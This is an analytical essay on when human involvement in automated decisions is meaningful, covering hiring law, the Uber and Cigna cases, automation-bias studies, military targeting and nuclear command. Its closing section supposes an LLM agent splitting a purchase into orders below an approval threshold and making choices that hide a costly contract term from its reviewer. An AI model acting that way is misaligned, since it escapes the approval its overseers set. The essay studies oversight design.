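A recruiter who glances at one database line before each rejection has taken part in the decision, but it would be odd to say that she made it. Lawyers and regulators therefore ask whether a human's involvement was "meaningful". American judges faced much the same question in the 1930s, when an official signed an order that other people had prepared.

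### "The one who decides must hear"

The US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The law entitled the agents to a full hearing first. An examiner took the evidence, and an acting secretary listened to the oral argument. The agents said the Secretary himself had not heard or read any of the evidence or argument and had relied on what his staff told him.

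In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that such a procedure would not be a hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," by which he meant that the Secretary had to consider the evidence before deciding. An examiner could still take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it.

The case went back to the lower court, where the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record of more than 10,000 pages and had read the briefs and the transcript of the argument. In 1938 the Supreme Court set the order aside because the agents had never had a proper chance to answer the case against them, and it declined to examine whether the Secretary had read enough. In 1941 it said that nobody should have questioned him about how he reached his conclusions. American courts have since generally presumed that officials considered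 the evidence, unless someone makes a strong showing of bad faith.

*Morgan* therefore left a demanding rule that is very hard to enforce. In the hiring example, software could do the work of the examiner and the subordinates, but the manager would have to consider the applications as well as the scores. Enforcement might be easier now than in 1941. Courts had good reasons not to question a cabinet member about his thoughts, but an employer's software can record which files a recruiter opened and for how long.

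### Five conditions

Human involvement is meaningful if the person could realistically have reached a different result. For a recruiter who reviews the second screen's rejections, that depends on five conditions:

- Information: she can see the application itself, so that she can notice what the software missed.
- Competence: she knows what the job requires and which mistakes the software tends to make.
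- Time: she has long enough to read the file and think about it.
- Authority: she can put an applicant back in the process without asking permission or getting into trouble.
- A real chance of a different result: if the facts called for it, she would in practice do so.

A recruiter can meet the first four conditions but fail the fifth. She might be tired, believe the software is always right, or have to write a page of reasons when she disagrees with it but none when she agrees.

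A recruiter can meet the fifth condition without ever disagreeing. If a job legally requires a licence and 50 applicants lack one, a careful recruiter will confirm all 50 rejections. She meets the condition if she would have noticed a 51st applicant who held a licence under her maiden name. Similarly, in Huq's example of the blue laptop screen, the friend who looked at the screen would have noticed a change of colour.

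### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, but Article 22D lets a minister decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement.

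Much less depends on the phrase now than under the EU's version. Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, and bans those that rely on certain pre-approved public-interest grounds for processing data. Otherwise, an employer with a lawful basis for using the data may let software reject people. Under Article 22C it must then tell them about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes this intervention, which comes after a solely automated decision, from the involvement that stops a decision from being solely automated. Article 22C doesn't apply if an employer can show meaningful involvement, so employers have an incentive to exaggerate what their recruiters do.

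The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. If an officer could have opened the file but never did, the decision would still not count as entirely automated.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March, explains how the regulator would judge human involvement under Article 22A. A reviewer should have the training to understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. She must act before the organisation applies the decision. She must also do so in every case, not just in occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. The organisation should also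 record what the reviewer did.

The draft may contain a loophole. It says that a system makes no decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human set, as when a shop's software refuses a type of payment card. The employer could describe its second screen that way, since a person chose to require a degree and the software only checks for one. The applicant would then get no safeguards, even though nobody looked at her file and the draft says elsewhere that designing a system is not meaningful involvement. The employer's argument is weaker if the software must judge whether a foreign qualification is equivalent to a degree, because it then evaluates her.

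One of the draft's examples also sets a rather low bar for meaningful involvement. It counts a manager as meaningfully involved when she reviews the data from an automated clock before warning an employee for lateness. Like the manager with the faulty warehouse scanner, she would not be able to tell from that data if the clock was wrong.

The ICO's consultation closed in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is expected to take effect no earlier than 2027.

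### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties make oversight possible but do not generally require anyone to approve each result.

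The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this as apparently the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law, but argues that it is unlikely to achieve much. The duty falls on the provider, but the causes of the bias include the reviewer's motivation and how her employer organises the work. For example, an employer could show its recruiters a daily warning about automation bias but still give them 400 files to review in a morning. It is also hard to prove that the bias affected a particular decision, because often nobody knows what the right result was.

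Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Where this requirement would be disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for police, border and asylum authorities, who are many of the likely users.

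A second person catches more errors if they judge the case without seeing the first person's answer. Suppose one officer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If a second officer has the same error rate and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. If the second officer instead sees the first one's answer and goes along with three-quarters of his mistakes, both will confirm 15 per cent, and the two signatures in the file won't show which kind of check took place.

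### California's three-part definition

An employer can also stay outside California's privacy rules if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer must understand the output, have the authority to change the result, and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision. The last requirement is the most useful because it means the reviewer must consider more than the score. A recruiter who sees only "Screen 2: fail" can't meet it if there is a CV she could have read.

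The three texts cover the five conditions unevenly:

| Condition | UK (ICO draft) | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and the system's limitations | The output and other relevant information |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Competence and training | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
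| Time | Before the decision takes effect, but no minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | To alter the decision | To disregard, override or reverse the output | To make or change the decision |
| Real chance of a different result | An actual impact on the outcome | Awareness of automation bias | Only implied by the duty to analyse |

None of them specifies how long a review should take. A fixed minimum would be clumsy, since some files take 20 seconds and others an hour. But without one, an organisation can meet every other condition on paper and leave reviewers no time to use them.

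### Uber's reviewers

The leading European judgment on a claim of human involvement concerns drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that the deactivations were not solely automated decisions, because a specialist team in Kraków reviewed the cases and at least two of its members had to agree. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this argument in 2021.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualified its reviewers to judge the cases, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the court also treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers on the Uber and Ola platforms as automated decisions.

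The appeal court in effect made Uber prove that its reviewers had done something. This seems right, because drivers could not know what happened in Kraków. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, point out that when a human's involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated, the GDPR gives people no right to learn about that human. The judgment also shows that following a two-person rule like the one in Article 14(5) proves little unless someone can say what the two people checked.

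In 2019, the administrative court of Lazio in Italy took a stricter view. The education ministry had used software to assign teachers to schools, and the software sent thousands of them to the wrong posts. The court held that software may only assist officials and could not fully replace human inquiry and judgement, even if it were perfect. On that reasoning, an employer couldn't defend a token review by showing that its software is accurate.

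In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed. The appeal may depend on when those reviews took place, because a driver whose account stays blocked while he waits for a review has already lost income to an automated decision.

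### Two records of human review

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked the questions, typed in the answers and could change the profile. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. Clerks had little time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors, while others thought the software was more objective than they were. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

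The American health insurer Cigna used software that compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If a treatment did not match the list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the refusal. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each. At twelve minutes each, the claims would have taken 60,000 hours instead of about 100.

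Cigna said that the report was misleading and that the software helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures. If the refusals followed from a simple list, reading the patient's file might have changed few of them. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no check for patients whose cases the list did not fit. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit over the system, plan members argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the lawsuit to continue, ruling only on whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed.

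Both systems predate the current rules, but the problem persists. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that the UK regulator found many employers who claimed to have humans review automated recruitment decisions did so inconsistently or superficially. Applicants therefore did not know that the decisions about them were in effect automated.

### Experiments on human review

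Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that research suggests they mostly can't. He also argued that these policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software and to blame the person on duty when it fails. He proposed that agencies show evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they use the software.

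The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people performed alone, software alone, and the two together. On average, people with software did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than both when people were better than the software, but worse than the software alone when the software was better.

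This meta-analysis measured how well people performed tasks, so its results are not evidence about whether a rejected applicant deserves a hearing. They do support Huq's argument against requiring human review everywhere to improve accuracy.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers protect people from discriminatory software. In the study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the software.

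Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a similar test with 528 people who chose between job candidates. With no software recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants chose its members up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations affected even some participants who thought they were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

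Training does not reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. The researchers inserted mistakes into the advice that half the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. The doctors could consult other sources and ignore the model. The trial was small, and the doctors were not treating real patients, but they had more expertise than most people who review software's decisions.

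People can notice a machine's mistakes in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each family before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, although they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they did not have to judge the score by itself. The participants in the hiring experiments had much less information. This supports California's requirement that reviewers consider other relevant information.

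### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the employer pays for 200 hours of reading per vacancy, which allows twelve minutes for each of the 1,000 applicants. If the process has a single checkpoint, where it stops until a human approves, the recruiter can use all twelve minutes there. With eight checkpoints, the recruiter has only 90 seconds at each.

In practice the loss is greater, because she has to open the file and remember who the applicant is every time. If B is the total time per applicant, k the number of checkpoints and s the start-up time at each, the time left for thinking is:

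**B − k × s**

With a start-up time of 45 seconds per checkpoint, one checkpoint leaves 11 minutes and 15 seconds. Eight checkpoints leave six minutes in total, split into 45-second pieces, and sixteen would leave no time.

The length of each review also matters. If comparing a CV with the fields that the software extracted from it takes four minutes, a recruiter who has 90 seconds at each of the eight checkpoints will not finish the comparison at any of them. A single twelve-minute review would give her enough time without adding to the total.

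Several short checks can still be better than one long one when the mistakes are easy to see. If each short check had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching a mistake, eight of them would catch it 83 per cent of the time. But the checks will seldom be independent if the same recruiter looks at the same summary each time. Eight checks also make sense if an early step is irreversible.

The employer can get more from its 200 hours by choosing which files to read. The five screens that each remove 15 per cent of applicants produce about 3,700 results and 556 rejections. If recruiters reviewed every result, they would have just over three minutes for each. Reading only the rejected files, before any letters go out, would give them more than 21 minutes per file. They could also spend some of that time sampling the successful applications.

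A legislator who adds checkpoints without adding time for review may reduce human judgement in the process. Adding reviewers may have the same effect. If two officers must verify a face match and their employer doesn't increase the total time, each gets half as long.

### Telling review from rubber-stamping

A reviewer's override rate is informative only if we know how often the software is wrong. The Polish clerks overrode 0.58 per cent of profiles. If software gets 6 of every 1,000 cases wrong, a perfect reviewer would override it 6 times, which is about the Polish rate. If it gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who overrides it 6 times has missed at least 94 mistakes. In Poland there was no independently established correct profile to compare with, so the low rate does not show that the clerks approved the profiles without thinking.

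Clerks can also be more involved than a low override rate suggests. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could have changed an answer on the form and run the software again, which would not appear as an override.

Planting mistakes gives the most direct further evidence. Suppose the employer adds 50 invented applications, which the software has wrongly rejected, to the 1,000 real ones. Two recruiters each override 1 per cent of the real rejections, but the first restores 40 of the invented applicants and the second restores 2. Only the first is clearly reviewing the files. The employer should also plant correct rejections, to check that the first recruiter isn't simply restoring everyone. Together the two tests estimate q and r in the expected-loss rule, the shares of wrong and correct results that a reviewer overturns. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto the screens of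 staff who check luggage.

Planted mistakes can also improve attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Reviewers of very accurate software face the same difficulty, because they rarely see a mistake. An employer therefore can't assume a recruiter who reviewed its old software well will do as well with a more accurate version.

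Time records are useful mainly for disproving a claim of review. A recruiter who had a four-page CV open for three seconds did not read it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may not have read it either. Written reasons help show that a review took place if they mention facts from the file that are not in the software's summary. Successful appeals can reveal mistakes that a reviewer missed, although many people who are wrongly rejected never appeal.

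Bad outcomes can be hard to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further domestic violence. Biber mentions a report that, of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, the system had classified 14 as low or non-specific risk. That is alarming, but if the system put most women in those categories, many victims would come from them even if the system had some ability to predict violence. An investigator would need to know how many women were in each category and what information the officers had when they reviewed the scores.

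The organisation has to collect most of this evidence, because applicants and drivers can't. Lazcoz and de Hert suggest using the data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis the GDPR already requires for some kinds of processing, to evaluate human involvement before and throughout a system's use. A UK employer whose recruiter restored only 2 of 50 wrongly rejected test applicants would then have good reason to treat its rejections as solely automated. It would have to tell applicants this and give them a way to reach someone who reads their files.

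## Human judgement across the steps of military targeting

In military policy, people seldom dispute that killing meets the significance threshold for requiring human judgement, though an employer can argue that rejecting one job applicant does not. The disagreement is about where in the process a human must exercise that judgement. Many people and machines contribute to an ordinary air strike, and the person who releases the weapon may know less about the target than most of the other people involved.

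On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the US government, the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers knew the agency's street address and worked out its position from the numbering of nearby streets, which is not a reliable way to locate a target. Military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Reviewers relied on those databases, and the crew hit the coordinates they had received. China has never accepted that the strike was a mistake. If the American account is right, humans took part at every stage and the bombs worked as intended, but nobody who approved the strike knew the building was an embassy.

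### Who decides what in a strike

Before anyone looks for a particular target, commanders set the aims of the campaign and issue rules of engagement. Their staff compile a list of places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals and embassies. When a target turns up during operations, American forces go through six steps, which they call the kill chain:

| Step | What happens | Who usually decides |
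|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or informants pick up a possible target | Intelligence staff choose where to look and what deserves attention |
| Fix | Analysts establish what it is and where it is | Analysts and sensor operators |
| Track | A drone or another sensor keeps it in view | Staff choose which sensors to move from other tasks |
| Target | Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and a lawyer advises | A commander approves or refuses |
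| Engage | The crew or operator attacks | The crew, who can often still call it off |
| Assess | Analysts judge the damage | The commander decides whether to strike again |

Forces can spend weeks preparing a planned strike, while a soldier under fire may go through all six steps alone in a few seconds.

The approval in the fourth step often has a significance threshold. American forces have at times required a more senior officer to approve a strike if the expected number of civilian deaths exceeded a set figure. Whether a strike exceeds the threshold therefore depends on an earlier estimate. If an analyst or a program counts four people in a house where twelve are asleep, a junior commander may approve a strike that should have gone to a general. Dividing an operation can have the same effect. Suppose a general must approve any strike expected to kill ten or more civilians. A junior commander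 could then approve two strikes on the same apartment block, each expected to kill eight.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

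This wording doesn't specify which of the six steps needs a human, partly because it is a rule about design and concerns what a weapon allows people to do. It also has to fit very different weapons. The operator of a guided missile may have time to choose a particular tank. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so they have to exercise their judgement beforehand, when they decide whether to switch the ship's guns to automatic. In a 2018 paper for international talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It wanted people involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, though they need not control it by hand.

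The directive's more specific rules require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and to stop or request further input from the operator if it can't. Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before forces receive them. This review is the human judgement that the directive specifies most precisely, and it may take place years before any strike. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from it, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against objects such as missiles.

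The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This arguably excludes software that combines sensor data and recommends targets, although its recommendations may do more to determine who dies than any component of the missile.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 phrase without clarifying it. A flexible phrase is useful when weapons change quickly. The GDPR's "similarly significantly affects" is just as vague, but judges can gradually give it a meaning because people like OQ bring cases. Survivors of an air strike generally can't sue under an internal Pentagon directive, so the phrase's meaning is left to the Pentagon, which it is supposed to restrain.

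The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee wants to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The committee's draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop these weapons, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House version was less specific, and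 Liang was unsure whether Congress would pass the Senate's text.

The Pentagon has revised its instructions on how to choose targets. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an unpublished version from April 2026 contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Baum and Laux's terms, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the revision describes only the future, or if the Pentagon does not count the earlier steps of targeting as critical.

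### Informing the President

American policy on nuclear weapons extends to those earlier steps. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes this and later statements. The promise covers the people who carry out the President's order ("executing") and also work done before the President decides ("informing").

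A Soviet case shows why human judgement matters in the steps that inform a decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He had no authority to launch a strike, so a rule requiring a human only for the final decision would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with software that passed the warning straight to leaders, who would have had only minutes to respond.

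The meaning of "in the loop" is less clear for someone who informs the President. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition doesn't fit an officer who checks a missile warning. Being in the loop might require her to examine the radar data herself, or only to read a summary written by software. According to the association, the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on any definitions.

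American statements since 2022 differ in how many steps they cover:

| Statement | What needs a human |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision |
| Joint statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act for the fiscal year 2025 | Executing the President's decision |
| US report on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, May 2026 | Informing and executing the President's decision, in all cases |
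| Senate committee draft, June 2026 (not law) | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

The Trump administration therefore confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers informing the President. It dropped the words "all actions critical to", perhaps only for brevity. Read literally, the new wording might require only one human somewhere among the advisers. The Senate committee did not include a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

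No formal review has replaced the one from 2022. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March 2026 that the review from Trump's first term was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is working on a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead.

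### Control spread over the whole process

States negotiating on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, have not agreed on which steps of targeting require human judgement. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes their draft of 18 December 2025, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" but does not tie it to the final act. Davidovic sees growing agreement that people can exercise this judgement before they deploy a weapon. Russia opposes such phrases in international agreements because international law does not define them.

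The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof had already given a reason not to look for control in the final act. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she considers how air forces carry out ordinary strikes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target did not choose the target, estimate the harm to civilians or do most of the legal analysis. Clouds may even prevent her from seeing the building.
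2. If meaningful human control had to lie in her final act, many ordinary strikes would already lack it.
3. But people do control these strikes, through intelligence work, planning, legal advice and approval.
4. So human control is spread over the targeting process, and a rule about it should cover that process.

A critic could accept the second step and conclude that many ordinary strikes lack adequate control. The embassy bombing partly supports this conclusion, because people worked at every stage and didn't prevent the mistake. Ekelhof's description of how forces work doesn't by itself show that they exercise enough control.

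Her argument also doesn't help every organisation that divides its work. The employer with 1,000 applicants could say that the executive who set the pass marks, the staff who chose the software and the manager share control, but none of them considered most of the applicants. In a planned strike, by contrast, analysts and lawyers examine the particular building. An autonomous weapon that searches an area and picks its own targets is closer to the hiring example, because people have approved only the type of target and the area to search.

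### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to test whether people control a process in which nobody makes every choice. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

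- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. American commanders had a strong reason to spare embassies, but the databases were out of date, so their forces would have bombed that spot whether it held an arms agency or an embassy. The process therefore failed the tracking condition, even though humans approved the strike. An automatic gun on a ship might meet the condition without anyone approving each shot, if it fired at missiles and reliably held its fire when an airliner approached.

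The tracing condition makes it harder to scapegoat someone. The captain of the USS John McCain didn't know that switching to manual mode removed several safeguards, so his presence alone would not satisfy the condition. If nobody understands a weapon well enough, its users lack meaningful control over it, and a force that wants such control should not use it.

Both conditions are difficult to apply. Commanders may want speed while the law requires care for civilians, so someone has to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can test for tracking. The test also requires knowing how a system would behave in untested situations. Still, the conditions are more useful than counting signatures, because they help investigators look for what went wrong in a process that humans approved at every step.

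### Everyone can point to someone else

If control is spread over many people, each can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In the embassy bombing, the bomber's crew trusted the planners, who trusted the CIA and the databases. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. An intelligence officer had doubted the target's location and raised his concern before the strike, but no one who heard it stopped the strike. Adding people to a process doesn't add much control if the person who notices a mistake can't halt the strike.

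A defender of distributed control can reply that sharing responsibility does not reduce it. If two people steal a piano, each is guilty of stealing the whole piano. The law also makes commanders liable for their subordinates' war crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But this doctrine concerns crimes, and bombing the wrong building because of an old database is usually not one. It also fits poorly when the mistake comes from software, which can't commit a crime.

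A force can make a named person responsible for each step of targeting and give that person the authority to stop the strike. The records that the Senate committee wants would help investigators find out which step went wrong. Both measures work only as long as a person makes the judgement at each important step.

### Software agents in the earlier steps

Davidovic argues that agents based on large language models could remove people from the steps that matter most, even if a human still approves each strike. Such an agent plans how to reach a goal, uses tools, checks the results and tries again. In one of her examples, a commander tells the agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to consult, which conflicting reports to rely on, how certain it needs to be and whether to ask a person before it answers. It may later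 assess the same scene differently because its memory includes a similar one that came before an ambush.

She calls these abilities initiative and interpretation. People had to program older software in advance with what to look for and when to ask for help. Davidovic doesn't claim that armies already leave all of this to language models. For instance, she found no public evidence that language models are central to Lattice, Anduril's system for combining data from thousands of sensors. But under its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon plans to develop agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain.

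Davidovic's argument has four steps:

1. For human judgement to count, it must at least form part of the explanation and justification of why forces struck this target.
2. The explanation usually lies in the aims of the operation and the data that identified the target.
3. An agent that combines the data interprets both of them.
4. So a human who only approves the result contributes too little.

She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

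Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but she thinks this is too remote from the outcome if the agent keeps revising its own plan. Another reply is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She argues that they could not keep up without another agent, and would then be judging whether the software worked properly instead of whether the target was the right one.

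The police officer in the prosecutor example is human, so the example does not depend on software. As Ekelhof points out, commanders have always relied on what their staff chose to show them. When an agent makes the selection, however, nobody can explain it or answer for it as an analyst could. Davidovic's argument therefore limits Ekelhof's, since control can be spread over a process only if people still make some of the judgements that determine the result.

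The prosecutor also had no way of seeing the video. A commander is in a better position if staff can open the reports that the agent discarded and have time to do so, but people who review software output in a hurry often just accept it. Davidovic also argues that even a fixed instruction to consult a human would need a language model to interpret it. This seems too strong, because ordinary software could refuse to send coordinates to a weapon until an analyst had confirmed them. Davidovic herself recommends that language models should not interpret every part of an agent's controls. Requiring confirmation would ensure that an analyst looks at the target, but not that the agent has shown the analyst the right evidence.

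Software could also prevent mistakes. Bloomberg News reports that some targeting experts hope automated checks against public maps will flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might have prevented the strike on the embassy in Belgrade. An agent could therefore improve tracking, because forces would hit the wrong building less often. But it could also weaken tracing, because nobody would understand why it had missed the remaining mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both, but people living near a target might reasonably prefer the system that makes fewer mistakes.

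Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She recommends better testing, less reliance on a human's final approval, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. One such limit would be to have an analyst use sources that the agent did not select to confirm what a target is before the commander sees the recommendation. In 1999, that would have meant asking someone who knew Belgrade what stood at those coordinates.

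## Which actions of a software agent need approval

The six steps of the kill chain and the employer's five screens are set before any target or applicant appears, so whoever writes a rule can mark the steps that need a human. An agent based on a language model makes its own list of steps after it receives the task, and it may change the list as it works. If a web page fails to load, it looks for another source. Given the same task a week later, it may divide the work differently. A rule for such an agent therefore has to name a kind of action, such as signing a contract, rather than a step number, and software must be able to recognise that action before the agent takes it.

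Splitting can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent needs approval for any purchase above €5,000, and a manager asks it to buy equipment for €12,000. If three shops each stock a third of the equipment, the agent places three orders of €4,000 without asking for approval.

### One contract and three places for a checkpoint

Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange office cleaning for up to €40,000 a year. The agent takes 240 actions. Most are reading web pages and filling in a spreadsheet, but it also sends eight emails, signs a contract and pays a deposit. The price is €3,000 a month, or €36,000 a year, which is within the budget. However, the contract runs for three years, so it commits the company to €108,000. If the company moves out of the office after one year, it will still owe €72,000.

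Four earlier choices led to the three-year term:

1. The manager had written that she needed a cleaner "soon", so the agent looked only at suppliers who could start within two weeks. This cut the list from 14 to 3.
2. In its emails, the agent mentioned that the company was flexible about the length of the contract, because that might lower the price.
3. Its spreadsheet compared monthly prices and had no column for length.
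4. It used the supplier's standard contract because the company's own template would have taken more work.

Each choice is easy to defend, and the manager might have made some of them herself. Together they made a cheap, long contract look clearly better than the alternatives.

If every action needed approval, the manager would get 240 requests. If she had an hour, she could spend 15 seconds on each. She would see all four choices, but to notice the problem she would have to remember the wording of an email while approving the columns of a spreadsheet. She would be more likely to catch an action that is plainly wrong by itself, such as deleting the company's supplier records.

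If the agent needed approval only for its plan, she would get one request and have a whole hour to consider it. She might notice that the agent intended to sign without consulting a lawyer, but she couldn't learn about the three-year term, because the agent hadn't seen any supplier's contract when it wrote the plan.

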